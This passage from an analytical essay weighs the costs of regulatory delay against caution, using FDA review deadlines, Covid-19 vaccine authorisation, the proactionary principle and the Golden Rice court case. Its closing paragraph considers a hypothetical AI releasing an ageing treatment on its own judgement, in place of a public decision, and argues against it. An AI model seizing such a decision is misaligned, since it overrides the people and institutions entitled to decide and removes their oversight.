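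Surprisingly, drugs launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad. Olson suggests this may be because companies take their strongest applications to the FDA first. If so, the difference doesn't show that launching there first made the drugs safer.

### Vouchers and staff losses in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the FDA, then under Marty Makary, announced a much more ambitious plan to speed up reviews. The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher promised a decision within one or two months of a complete application. As McGovern (2026) describes in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, a company could qualify if its drug served one of five national priorities. It could submit its data in instalments, talk to reviewers more often and have a council from several disciplines consider the drug. It could not sell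 the voucher or use it for another product.

The priorities included making drugs in the United States and lowering their prices. Those may be good goals, but they don't make a drug safer or easier to assess, and they give officials wide discretion over whose application is reviewed first. Outside experts kept questioning how the agency chose the winners, according to *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (Barrie, 2026). The FDA did hold a public hearing. Companies suggested improvements there, and RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA’s CNPV program* also recorded several critics.

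The FDA awarded 22 vouchers, but none since Makary left in May 2026. Liu (2026) reported in November that the agency had quietly shelved the scheme (*FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*). The health department, which oversees the FDA, says the pilot is still running. The agency also appears to have stopped publishing the letters in which it tells companies why it hasn't approved their drugs. Those letters were one of the few ways patients could learn why they were still waiting for a drug.

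Meanwhile the FDA has lost much of what the fees paid for. Many staff left in 2025, and the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It also has no permanent commissioner. The White House withdrew its nominee at the last moment, and Gardner (2026) reported on December 1, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, that some analysts don't expect a permanent one for the rest of President Trump's term.

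The effects of these changes on patients aren't known yet. Twenty-two vouchers are too few for a comparison like Carpenter's, and the safety problems he counted often took years to emerge. His findings give some reason to worry about a two-month deadline, particularly with fewer staff to meet it. They don't apply to Makary's single-trial default, which concerned the evidence required rather than the deadline.

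### More reviewers or less time to think

An application can spend a year at the FDA and sit unread for most of it. Hiring reviewers shortens this wait at almost no risk to patients, because nobody learns anything about the drug during it. The drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005. Some of the time saved after 1992 must have come from cutting this wait, though none of these studies shows how much.

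A deadline can also reduce the time reviewers spend thinking, asking for advice and arguing about the label. Olson's and Carpenter's results suggest that this happened and that some patients were harmed. The harm looks avoidable. The FDA began to relax its adherence to the deadlines in 2008, and when Congress renewed the law in 2012, reviewers got about two more months for most new drugs. Everyone waiting for a drug faced a modest delay, but reviewers were less rushed near the deadline.

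In the ageing treatment example, the equivalent of hiring reviewers would be spending money and effort on the debate, so that people don't lose six months waiting for a committee to meet or for someone to work out how the treatment would affect pensions. An AI could do a lot of that work. The public would still decide, and might well take much less than two years.

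## COVID-19 vaccines, speed and public trust

A new vaccine usually takes 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve, according to Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, published in April 2026 by the British public inquiry she chairs. In 2020 the German company BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer did it in about eleven months. People were dying of Covid all that time, and unlike the deaths in the critics' invisible graveyard, theirs were counted daily, which makes it possible to estimate the harm done by an additional week of official caution. Trust also matters more here than for most prescription drugs, because a vaccine for a whole population does little good if people won't take it.

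### From design to first dose

Work on the vaccine began in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. Pfizer and BioNTech's timetable then went like this:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory and animal work | January to late April 2020 | About 3½ months |
| Small trials to choose a version and a dose | Late April to late July | 3 months |
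| Main trial, up to the first result | 27 July to 9 November | 3½ months |
| Rest of the safety follow-up, and application to the FDA | 9 to 20 November | 11 days |
| Review in Britain | 17 November to 1 December | 2 weeks |
| Review in the United States | 20 November to 11 December | 3 weeks |
| Authorisation to first public dose | Britain 8 December, US 14 December | 7 days and 3 days |

Manufacturing isn't in the table because it ran alongside the other stages. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) describes how companies began large-scale production during the trials, overlapped the trial phases, and did some animal studies at the same time as human ones. By the end of 2020 the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the doses already made would have been worthless.

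British officials took similar risks with their own time. In *Witness Statement of Dame June Munro Raine CBE*, Raine (2025) describes how the British medicines regulator she ran, the MHRA, prepared to test vaccine batches. Its laboratories started setting up the tests in mid-2020, before they knew whether any vaccine worked. In one case they cut the preparation from the usual 6 to 12 months to under two weeks. They certified a batch the same day the government authorised the vaccine.

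The British review also took longer than the two weeks shown in the table. BioNTech had been sending the MHRA data since October, according to a Pfizer statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). In this process, called a rolling review, regulators read each batch of results as it arrives instead of waiting for a complete file. According to expert evidence to the Inquiry, the rolling review did not make the vaccines less safe or effective.

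### Which weeks could a different rule have saved?

No rule could have sped up the laboratory work much. The length of the main trial depended mostly on how quickly participants caught Covid, since researchers need enough cases to compare the vaccine with the placebo. Pfizer had planned to first analyze the results at 32 cases, but dropped that plan after talks with the FDA and agreed to wait for at least 62. By the time those talks and the testing were finished, there were 94 cases. An earlier analysis would probably have given an answer in October.

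The FDA also wanted at least half the participants to have two months of safety follow-up after their second dose. Pfizer reached that point in mid-November, so after the efficacy result came in, the requirement delayed the application by at most eleven days. If the result had come in October, the wait would have been longer. Together the two decisions may have caused a delay of up to a month.

Regulatory review was the last stage at which time could have been saved. The FDA analysed the trial data itself and held a public meeting of outside advisers on 10 December. If it had finished when the British did, Americans could have had the vaccine ten days sooner. The European Union's regulator took until 21 December. According to British evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the terms of these later approvals were not significantly different from Britain's, so the additional days don't seem to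 have changed the decision, though nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

Russia took a more radical option in August 2020, when it authorised its Sputnik V vaccine after only small trials. The vaccine later did well in its main trial, but fewer than half of Russians were fully vaccinated by December 2021. Many Russians distrusted their government's medical claims anyway, so it is hard to know how much the early approval contributed to the low uptake.

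### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In March 2020, the philosopher Nir Eyal and two epidemiologists proposed a faster alternative to the main trial in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020). Researchers would first find a dose of virus that reliably infected healthy people aged 20 to 45 without making them unusually ill. They would then give about 100 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, wait for immunity to develop, and expose them all to the virus. Such a trial needs far fewer people and less time because everyone is exposed.

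Supporters of human challenge trials argued that volunteers can consent to the risk of being deliberately infected, just as firefighters and living organ donors consent to the risks they take. The risk would also be lower than it sounds, because the volunteers would be young, closely monitored and first in line for treatment, and many of them would probably have caught the virus anyway.

A vaccine that protects a healthy 25-year-old may not protect an 80-year-old, and a study of 100 people is too small to reveal uncommon side effects. Eyal and colleagues therefore added a second study of at least 3,000 vaccinated people, including the elderly, which would have taken several months and used up much of the time saved. The ordinary Pfizer trial enrolled about 44,000 people and produced an efficacy result and two months of safety data in under four months. But Eyal and colleagues were writing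 when people expected a vaccine to take at least a year to 18 months, and the ordinary trial could have taken longer if infections had been rarer that autumn.

Britain eventually ran an infection study. The government's Vaccine Taskforce commissioned a consortium to prepare one in early 2020, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The first volunteer did not start until 6 March 2021 (*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*), three months after public vaccination began.

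*Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults* (Killingley, Mann and Kalinova, 2022) describes a study in which researchers put a small dose of the virus in the noses of 36 people aged 18 to 29. Eighteen developed an infection. None became seriously ill, though 15 lost some or all of their sense of smell or found it distorted. The results, published in March 2022, helped researchers understand how an infection develops, but the study did not test a vaccine. According to *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, it was still the only human challenge study that anyone had set up and run during a pandemic as of 2025.

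Human challenge trials are feasible, although a trial of 36 people has too few people to rule out a small risk of death. They might save time in another pandemic if the laboratories, ethical rules and supply of virus were ready sooner, but it's much harder to argue that they would have saved many weeks in 2020.

### First doses first

Another proposal was to keep the same authorisation date but postpone second doses until more people had had a first. In the Pfizer trial, people got their second dose three weeks after the first. Tabarrok, the economist who blamed the FDA for the slow approval of beta-blockers, was among those who supported the postponement.

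Suppose one dose gives 80% protection and two give 95%. With 100 doses, a clinic can give 50 people two each, which is equivalent to fully protecting 47 or 48. Or it can give 100 people one each, which is equivalent to fully protecting 80. Giving two doses each is better only if one dose protects less than half as well as two, or if its protection soon wears off.

Nobody had tested a longer gap between doses of this vaccine, and critics feared that half-protected people would help resistant variants spread. At the end of December 2020, Britain nevertheless extended the gap to as much as twelve weeks, while the United States kept to the tested schedule. Later British research found that the longer gap gave older people a stronger antibody response, so the risk seems to have been worth taking.

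### What did a week's delay cost?

About 2,500 Americans a day were dying of Covid in mid-December 2020, or 17,500 a week. Most of them would have died even if the FDA had acted a week earlier, because there was no dose for them. The first American shipment was about 2.9 million doses for some 330 million people. Eyal and colleagues wrote that each week would be "accompanied by many thousands of deaths", which is more careful than attributing all of those deaths to delay.

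The best-known estimate of what the vaccines achieved comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They fitted a model of the epidemic to deaths in 185 countries and territories, then ran it again without vaccines. The difference was 14.4 million deaths averted in the first year if the model used officially reported deaths, and 19.8 million if it used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. Their figures allow a rough estimate for the United States, on these assumptions:

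1. An earlier decision would not have produced any more vaccine. It would only have let people use existing doses sooner.
2. Each dose given a week earlier provides one more week of protection.
3. American doses did as much good as the average dose in high-income countries, which averted 37 to 46 deaths per 10,000 doses during the year.
4. The average dose had been in use for about 26 weeks by the end of that year. A week of protection was therefore worth 1.4 to 1.8 deaths averted per 10,000 doses.

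On these assumptions, using the first shipment a week sooner would have saved 400 to 500 people. That estimate is probably too low, because it was midwinter and many early doses went to people at high risk. Americans over 75 numbered about 23 million and accounted for around 60% of the deaths. If every dose in the shipment had gone to someone in that group and worked perfectly, using it a week sooner would have saved about 1,300 people.

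The assumption about supply matters most. GAO reports that companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021. If all of those had reached people a week earlier, the saving would have been much larger:

| What happens a week earlier | American deaths averted |
|---|---|
| People get the first 2.9 million doses, with average benefit | 400–500 |
| People over 75 get all of those doses, with perfect protection | About 1,300 |
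| People get all 63.7 million doses released by the end of January | 9,000–11,000 |
| Everybody is fully protected at once | 17,500 |

The third row would have required factories to run a week ahead as well, and they were short of equipment, staff and ingredients. GAO found that one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. But clinics were also slow to use the doses they had, and a week's head start would have helped them get organised. The week at the FDA probably led to between several hundred and a few thousand American deaths, well below the weekly death toll. Production continued during the review, so the doses made that week were available when it ended. The delay would have caused many more deaths if companies had waited for approval before they started manufacturing.

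Another shortcut, dividing the worldwide total of 14.4 to 19.8 million deaths averted by 52, gives an answer that is far too high. The result is 277,000 to 381,000 deaths a week, several times the roughly 67,000 that countries were reporting. Watson and colleagues compared the real year with one in which nobody had vaccines but people still relaxed their precautions just as much. That is a reasonable way to measure the effect of vaccines over a year, but most of the benefit came once doses were plentiful, so a short delay in December would have removed less than an average week's share of it.

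The total is also disputed. In *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) estimate that vaccines averted only 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million. Scaling the American estimates in the same proportion would reduce the first row of the table to about 70 deaths and the third to about 1,500. The second row would not change, because it is based on deaths that actually occurred. Ioannidis and colleagues also estimate that vaccines saved 15 million life-years, about six for each death averted, because most of the people saved were old.

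Slow supply harmed poorer countries far more than slow reviews did. Watson and colleagues estimate that another 599,300 people would have lived if every country had met the World Health Organization's target of fully vaccinating 40% of its eligible population by the end of 2021. Ninety-six countries and territories missed the target because richer countries had bought much of the supply, manufacturers delivered late, and some people didn't want the vaccine.

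### Did speed put people off?

Many Americans were worried about haste before any vaccine was available. The Pew Research Center found that the share who would definitely or probably get vaccinated fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, when President Trump was talking about having a vaccine before the election. By late November it had recovered to 60%. The FDA had published its two-month rule by then, but the first trial results had also come out and were excellent, so the recovery can't be attributed to the rule alone.

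Health workers had doubts too. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions and Drivers of Immunization Practices for COVID-19 Vaccines* surveyed 632 American pharmacists that autumn. About 67% were willing to take a vaccine within a year of its approval, and 78% after more than a year. The shares willing to recommend one to others were 63% and 81%. In *The Risk Seems Too High*, a study of people's written comments about the vaccines, one respondent wrote, "It was made way too fast for me to trust it at all."

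*Perceptions of the safety, development, and approval process* reports a survey of 645 insured people in Texas, conducted when vaccines first became available. Of those who thought the authorisation had taken an appropriate amount of time, 93% planned to get vaccinated, compared with 68% of those who were neutral. The pattern was similar for opinions about whether the process was transparent. But people who already dislike vaccines may complain about the speed simply because it's a respectable reason to refuse.

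Experiments avoid this problem by randomly varying the approval procedure. *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, published in October 2020, asked people to choose between hypothetical vaccines that differed in several ways, including whether the FDA had fully approved them or only authorised them for emergency use. Emergency authorisation lowered the chance that someone would choose a vaccine by about 3 percentage points, while raising efficacy from 50% to 90% increased it by about 16 points. A second experiment, *Public attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccination*, also found that emergency authorisation made people less willing to be vaccinated. The procedure therefore seems to have a real but fairly small effect, at least on what people say they would do.

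### The pauses of spring 2021

In March 2021, doctors in several European countries reported rare blood clots in people who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine. By 16 March, 17 EU states had suspended it, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later the EU's regulator announced that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most of these countries soon resumed using it. Critics of the pause warned that it would frighten people away from vaccines in general.

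Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with 9 that did not. Uptake of first doses of any COVID-19 vaccine was half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be chance. Uptake of the AstraZeneca vaccine was half a percentage point higher in those countries.

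*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* seems to contradict this. It found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspension, though most of the effect soon disappeared. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, reported no significant changes between Dutch surveys before and after the suspension.

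These results conflict less than they appear to. Jain and Lorgelly had data only every three weeks, so they would have missed a scare that lasted one week. Their statistics also imply a margin of error of about six points either way for first doses, too wide to rule out a four-point drop. Doses were still scarce, so if one person backed out, the next in the queue could take the appointment, and a fall in confidence need not have reduced the number of vaccinations. The pause may have done more harm to this vaccine's reputation. A poll that March found that people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call it unsafe than safe.

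The United States paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April after six reports of clots in the brain and resumed it ten days later, according to *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* found that reactions to the pause depended on how much people already trusted the health authorities. People put off by the pause became warier of all the Covid vaccines. But the share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant had been rising before the pause and levelled off afterwards.

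The clots turned out to be a side effect of both vaccines, and 12 of the 28 countries that Jain and Lorgelly studied later stopped giving AstraZeneca's to younger people. A regulator that had kept quiet to protect confidence would have had to explain its silence. The evidence gives little support to the fear that a short, well-explained pause does lasting damage to trust, but it doesn't show that pauses build trust either.

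### How much delay is trust worth?

A trusted procedure can save lives if it persuades more people to take the vaccine, whether or not legitimacy matters for its own sake. One percentage point of American adults is about 2.6 million people, or 5.2 million doses. At the average benefit that Watson and colleagues found in high-income countries, those doses would avert 19,000 to 24,000 deaths over the year. This overstates the benefit, because people who hesitate are often younger and at less risk. But even at a tenth of that benefit, one more point of uptake would save around 2,000 lives, about as many as a week's delay probably lost. A week spent on a public meeting and a careful reading of the data could therefore save as many lives as it lost if it raised uptake by about one percentage point.

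Nobody has shown that a three-week review, rather than a two-week one, changed people's willingness to be vaccinated. The experiments compared emergency authorisation with full approval. Full approval came on 23 August 2021, more than eight months after the emergency authorisation (Bailey and Wilson, 2022, *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*). If vaccination had waited until then, three more percentage points of uptake could not have made up for losing most of a year in which vaccines prevented an estimated 6.4 to 8 million deaths in high-income countries.

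The same calculation applies to the ageing treatment. The AI's 90% forecast is about what people would decide after two years of debate. Some might refuse a treatment released without that debate, which would reduce the lives saved by not waiting. If this effect were as small as in the vaccine experiments, it would justify a delay of weeks rather than years.

Some distrust also has causes that a longer review can't fix. Almost 87% of adults in England had had at least one dose by July 2021, but Hallett found lower uptake in poorer areas and some ethnic minority communities, partly because people there lacked confidence in the authorities. Salman Waqar, a doctor who gave evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, agreed that one reason was the health service's past communication with the Home Office, the ministry that handles immigration. His written statement also mentioned the speed of vaccine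 development. Hallett recommends consulting local networks about how to run vaccination campaigns. Officials can do that during the trials, so it need not delay the vaccine.

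## The proactionary principle and the case of Golden Rice

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require restricting an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. In 2004 Max More, a philosopher who wants people to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits, proposed a rival, the proactionary principle, which is to protect the freedom to innovate and count the opportunities lost to restrictions. The principle generalizes the complaint of the FDA's critics, and More cites one of them, Sam Kazman, in support. Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, is a good test of the principle. People have argued about the crop for more than 20 years, and two economists have estimated what the delay cost India.

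### Two forms of the precautionary principle

The weak form of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. It doesn't oblige anyone to ban anything. According to *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016), more states have accepted this wording than any other.

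The strong form comes from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They dropped the requirements that the damage be serious and the measures cost-effective. Under their version, any threat of harm to health or the environment calls for precaution, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. American drug law has placed the burden there since 1962. The Wingspread participants also wanted an open, democratic process that includes the people who might be affected.

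*Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks the precautionary principle contradicts itself because precautions create risks too. His example is the drug lag. Long testing protects patients from bad drugs but deprives them of good ones, so either longer or shorter testing could count as the cautious policy. Stirling replies that precaution applies to every option, including doing nothing. That removes the contradiction, but a principle that applies equally to selling a drug and withholding it can't determine which to do. Stirling accepts this, and treats precaution as a way of examining the options rather than a rule for choosing between them.

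### What More proposed

More's *The Proactionary Principle* begins from the claim that the freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". Anyone who wants to restrict a technology therefore bears the burden of proof. Decision makers should count the opportunities lost through a restriction as well as its direct costs, and should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly likely. If the technology also brings benefits, they should discount the harm according to how easily people could adapt to it.

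Under the proactionary principle, known and proven threats take priority over hypothetical ones. Natural risks count the same as technological ones, so a death from old age would weigh as much as a death from a treatment for ageing. More's revision, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), adds detail on how officials should stay objective by publishing how they made their forecasts, picking disinterested experts and having somebody argue the opposite case.

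Thalidomide is a hard case for More's burden of proof. When Frances Kelsey first asked Merrell about harm to the fetus, she suspected a risk, but her evidence was a report of nerve damage in adults. She could not have shown that birth defects were likely. More could answer that patients lost little by waiting because other sedatives were available, and he does tell decision makers to consider substitutes. But Kelsey would probably have lost if she had needed to prove her case first.

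More also changed his mind about the public, or at least changed his text. More (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft he circulated that November, goes further than the July version:

| Version | How to judge risks | The public's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | By "available science, not popular perception" | None specified |
| July 2005 | By science "rather than collective emotional reactions" | Everyone affected can give input, and their interests count |
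| November 2005 | As in July | As in July, but people also make their own trade-offs "whenever feasible" |

The additions bring him closer to Wingspread, although he omitted its call for a democratic process when he quoted it. A year later, More (2006) still warned against letting people's fears govern decisions, but he also wanted public discussion to keep politicians from simply serving special interests. In his scheme, the public can inspect the reasoning and object to it but does not get a vote.

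The writer Kevin Kelly proposed a simpler version of the principle in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, published on The Technium. He argues that early tests miss effects that appear only once a technology is common. People worried that the first cars might explode, not that cars would create suburbs and long commutes. He concludes that society should try new things immediately, keep testing them, compensate victims quickly and find better uses for harmful technologies instead of banning them.

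The history of drugs partly supports Kelly, since an ordinary trial would have missed most of practolol's abdominal injuries. But the Vioxx case showed that learning by use protects people only if someone monitors for harm and acts on what they find.

### Taking risks with other people's lives

The sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipinska go further than More in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). More mainly wants governments to stop getting in the way, whereas Fuller and Lipinska want the state to encourage risky experiments and accept that many people may be harmed on the way to large benefits for those who come later.

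Holbrook and Briggle describe the scheme Fuller set out in earlier articles, in which a reformed welfare state would reward people for taking risks and protect everyone from the consequences. Fuller prefers the state to companies because companies pursue profit rather than human potential. He admires what he calls the moral entrepreneur, someone who turns a crisis, often of her own making, into a chance to learn. Holbrook and Briggle suspect that his outrageous tone is partly meant to start an argument.

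This version is much harder to defend than letting a dying patient try an unproven drug. The patients who took ddI before its approval chose the risk and stood to gain from it. In Fuller and Lipinska's society, one person could suffer from an experiment that benefits somebody else decades later. Compensation doesn't solve this, because the costs of delay objection itself relies on the fact that nobody can compensate the dead, and that includes people who die in a failed experiment.

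### Do the two principles differ in practice?

Holbrook and Briggle think the difference between the proactionary and precautionary principles is mostly one of degree. They place the two at different points on a spectrum from acting with no knowledge to acting only with complete knowledge. Serious supporters of More don't want to release unknown chemicals untested, nor do serious supporters of precaution want to shut down industry. More allows restrictions on likely and severe harms, and many defenders of precaution count the harm from doing nothing, so officials who follow different principles could easily write the same regulation.

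People can also use a single principle to defend opposite policies. In the dispute over fracking, which extracts oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock, environmentalists and investors can both claim to be avoiding the worst outcome, because environmentalists most fear polluted water and investors most fear a poor return. Holbrook and Briggle point out that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is cautious about fracking and keen on solar power. A cynical reading is that people pick whichever principle supports what they already want.

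That seems right when there is plenty of evidence, but the burden of proof matters a lot when there isn't. If there were little evidence about a drug, the American rules from before 1962 would let it onto the market by default, while today's rules would keep it off.

Holbrook and Briggle would rather talk about the "burden of risk". In each case, supporters and opponents would work out together who should do the research, who would bear which harms and who would remedy them. This is an improvement, because it makes people say openly that patients bear the risk of a slow approval. But the discussion takes time, and until it ends the product is either on sale or not, so a default is still needed.

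### When nobody can calculate the risk

Ordinary risk assessment multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. Stirling's defence of precaution is that regulators often don't know one or both of these numbers. He distinguishes four situations:

| | The possible outcomes are clear | The outcomes are unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities are known** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Probabilities are unknown** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

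The damage to the ozone layer is one of his examples of ignorance. Experts had not expected the mechanism by which certain chemicals destroy ozone, so they couldn't assign it a probability. In cases of ambiguity, people may agree on what will happen and still disagree about whether it is good. The debate over the ageing treatment is partly of this kind, because people can't learn from more laboratory work whether a much longer life is worth having.

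In these situations Stirling wants regulators to consult more kinds of expert, look for gaps in their knowledge and compare alternatives. The result could be monitoring, labels or liability rules rather than a ban. He says precaution steers innovation instead of stopping it, because restricting one technology helps its competitors. Limits on genetically modified crops, for instance, favour breeders who use genetic tests to choose which ordinary plants to cross.

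This is a good answer to the charge that precaution is hostile to technology in general, but a weaker answer to the costs of delay objection. A competing technology may serve society just as well in 20 years and still arrive too late for a patient who needs treatment now. Ignorance is also not always a reason to wait, because people learn from a delay only if they use it to investigate. Starting on a small scale under close observation might teach them more than an idle delay would.

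### How economists arrived at 1.4 million life-years

Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and makes them more likely to die of infections. It is common in places where poor families eat little besides rice. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had engineered rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A and which gives the grain its yellow colour.

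The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman published the best-known estimate of the harm from delay in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014). They concluded that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over the previous decade. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

1. The rice had been available since the early 2000s, so India could have begun to introduce it then.
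2. Earlier research gives an estimate of how much death and disease the rice would prevent each year. Adding up the years of delay gives the loss.
3. A government that passes up such a benefit must see some cost in approving the rice. Part of the explanation could be option value, since approval is hard to reverse and more information might arrive.
4. Even allowing for that, officials must have acted as if approval would cost at least $199 million a year. Wesseler and Zilberman took this as a measure of how powerful the opposition was.

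The 1.4 million life-years come from the first two steps, not from a count of actual deaths. They include years of blindness and illness, weighted by severity. Spread over ten years, the total is about 140,000 life-years a year. A 2006 study by Stein, Sachdev and Qaim estimated the annual benefit for India at about 200,000 life-years on pessimistic assumptions and 1.4 million on optimistic ones. By comparison, the 140,000 is fairly modest, provided that farmers could have grown the rice.

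### Was the rice ready?

In *Disembedding grain* (2016), the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover found little support for the claim that activists had delayed Golden Rice. They studied the Philippines, where the leading breeding programme was based. Breeders there still could not get Golden Rice to yield as well as the varieties farmers already grew, and had not yet asked the government to approve it for sale. Protesters had destroyed a trial plot in 2013, but the breeders were also testing the rice at other sites.

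The official record fits Wesseler and Zilberman's account. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals (2024), the government's Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice) applied in February 2017 for the permits that led to the rice's approval. That is about 15 years after the start of the delay that Wesseler and Zilberman describe.

The rice of 2000 also contained very little beta-carotene. A version with up to 23 times as much appeared in 2005. In 2017, Indian researchers reported that when they bred an early line of this improved rice into a popular local variety, the plants grew badly because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes. The estimate therefore has the same weakness as the larger beta-blocker totals, which count the delay from too early a date. These problems also undermine the $199 million figure, because a government's failure to approve a product doesn't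 reveal its view of the product if nobody has offered it a finished version.

Potrykus blamed regulation for much of the development time, arguing that the rules made every experiment and field trial slower and more expensive. If he is right, the rice was "not ready" partly because of precaution. Peltzman made a similar argument about drugs that companies never developed, and both are difficult to test. Regulators didn't cause the disrupted gene, though easier field trials might have exposed the problem sooner. Regulation may be responsible for some of the 1.4 million life-years lost, but there is no good basis for attributing all of them to it.

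More's principle also requires decision makers to consider substitutes, and Golden Rice had some. The Philippine government had been handing out vitamin capsules and promoting fortified food, and national surveys found that the share of young children with vitamin A deficiency fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008. Some children were still deficient, so the rice could still have helped, but an estimate that compares it with doing nothing will overstate what people lost by waiting.

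### The permit and the courts

From 2017 onwards it becomes much easier to say who was responsible for the delay:

| Date | What happened in the Philippines |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | PhilRice applies for permits for field trials and for use as food |
| May 2019 | The government permits field trials |
| December 2019 | It approves the rice as food |
| July 2021 | It permits commercial growing |
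| October 2022 | Opponents petition the Supreme Court, which later refers the case to the Court of Appeals |
| April 2024 | The Court of Appeals revokes the commercial permit |

The petitioners included Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists. They complained that officials had approved the rice without answering their objections or holding a genuine public consultation. The government replied that it had posted notices and that the local councils at both trial sites had held hearings and supported the trials. Its own assessors had found the rice as safe as ordinary rice and expected it to supply up to 30–50% of a person's daily vitamin A requirement.

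The judges revoked the commercial permit because an earlier trial had not met a participation requirement. The rules required a local biosafety committee at each trial site, with an elected local official among its members. When PhilRice applied to hold a trial in the province of Isabela, nobody sat on the committee there in that role. One member was an elected village councillor, but the application listed her as president of a rural club, and the judges would not assume that she had acted as a local official. PhilRice asked to change the committee eight days after the trial permit was issued, which the judges decided was too late. The trial permit was therefore invalid, as was the commercial permit that depended on it.

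They also ruled that cases without full scientific certainty must be resolved by applying the precautionary principle. They banned commercial growing until the agencies submitted proof of safety and of compliance with the law. Requiring proof of safety is closer to the strong form of the principle than to the weak one.

The court modified its decision in August 2024 but kept the ban on growing Golden Rice, and PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). The ban was still in force, and government projects to help introduce the rice had also stopped.

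The dispute has not kept every engineered rice out of the country. In April 2026 the government approved commercial growing of a variety with extra iron and zinc, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes crop biotechnology. MASIPAG wants that approval suspended as well. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that the network blames poor nutrition on poverty and low wages and thinks the country should deal with those instead.

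More's complaint about lost opportunities is much stronger after July 2021 than before it. By then a finished product existed, the responsible agencies had assessed it, and the known threat was a deficiency that harms children. A proportionate response to the missing official might have been to repeat the committee's assessment in Isabela while growing continued under close monitoring. The petitioners argued that the elected member was part of the risk assessment and gave local people a voice in it, and the judges agreed.

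### Who decides?

More's principle would help a Philippine official decide what to weigh. It gives her a reason to count the children who go without vitamin A, to treat a crossbred plant and an engineered one alike, and to ask what else could supply the vitamin. It doesn't settle whether an elected councillor has to sit on the committee or whether a court may overrule the agriculture department, and two people who agree on every number could still disagree about those questions.

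His November 2005 draft comes closest to an answer, in the clause about letting people make their own trade-offs. That works fairly well for eating Golden Rice, because shoppers can see that it's yellow and buy something else. It works less well for growing it, since a farmer might worry about seed or pollen from a neighbour's field, although rice mostly pollinates itself. It works worse still for the ageing treatment, because people who refuse the drug can't opt out of its effects on pensions and jobs.

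People can only make their own trade-offs if they are told what they are choosing. In 2008, researchers fed Golden Rice to about two dozen Chinese schoolchildren without telling their parents that it was genetically engineered. The study found that the rice supplied vitamin A well, but a journal retracted the paper in 2015 because of problems with consent and ethical approval, not because the measurements were wrong. The researchers gave opponents a real grievance by not getting proper consent, and they lost the use of evidence that favoured the rice.

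More's burden of proof also leaves open who decides whether the people who want a restriction have proved their case. In a dispute over a drug or a crop, that is usually an agency or a court, but people may still question its independence. In September 2025, while the Golden Rice appeal was pending, ISAAA and the seed company Bayer held a workshop where judges and others called for a "calibrated, risk-based" use of the precautionary principle. MASIPAG could reasonably bring that up if it loses.

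An AI that released the ageing treatment on its own judgement would be in a worse position, because it would be both the innovator and the judge of whether the objectors had proved their case. More's principle gives the AI a reason to count the people who die during the two-year debate, but the AI would need a separate argument for taking over the decision.

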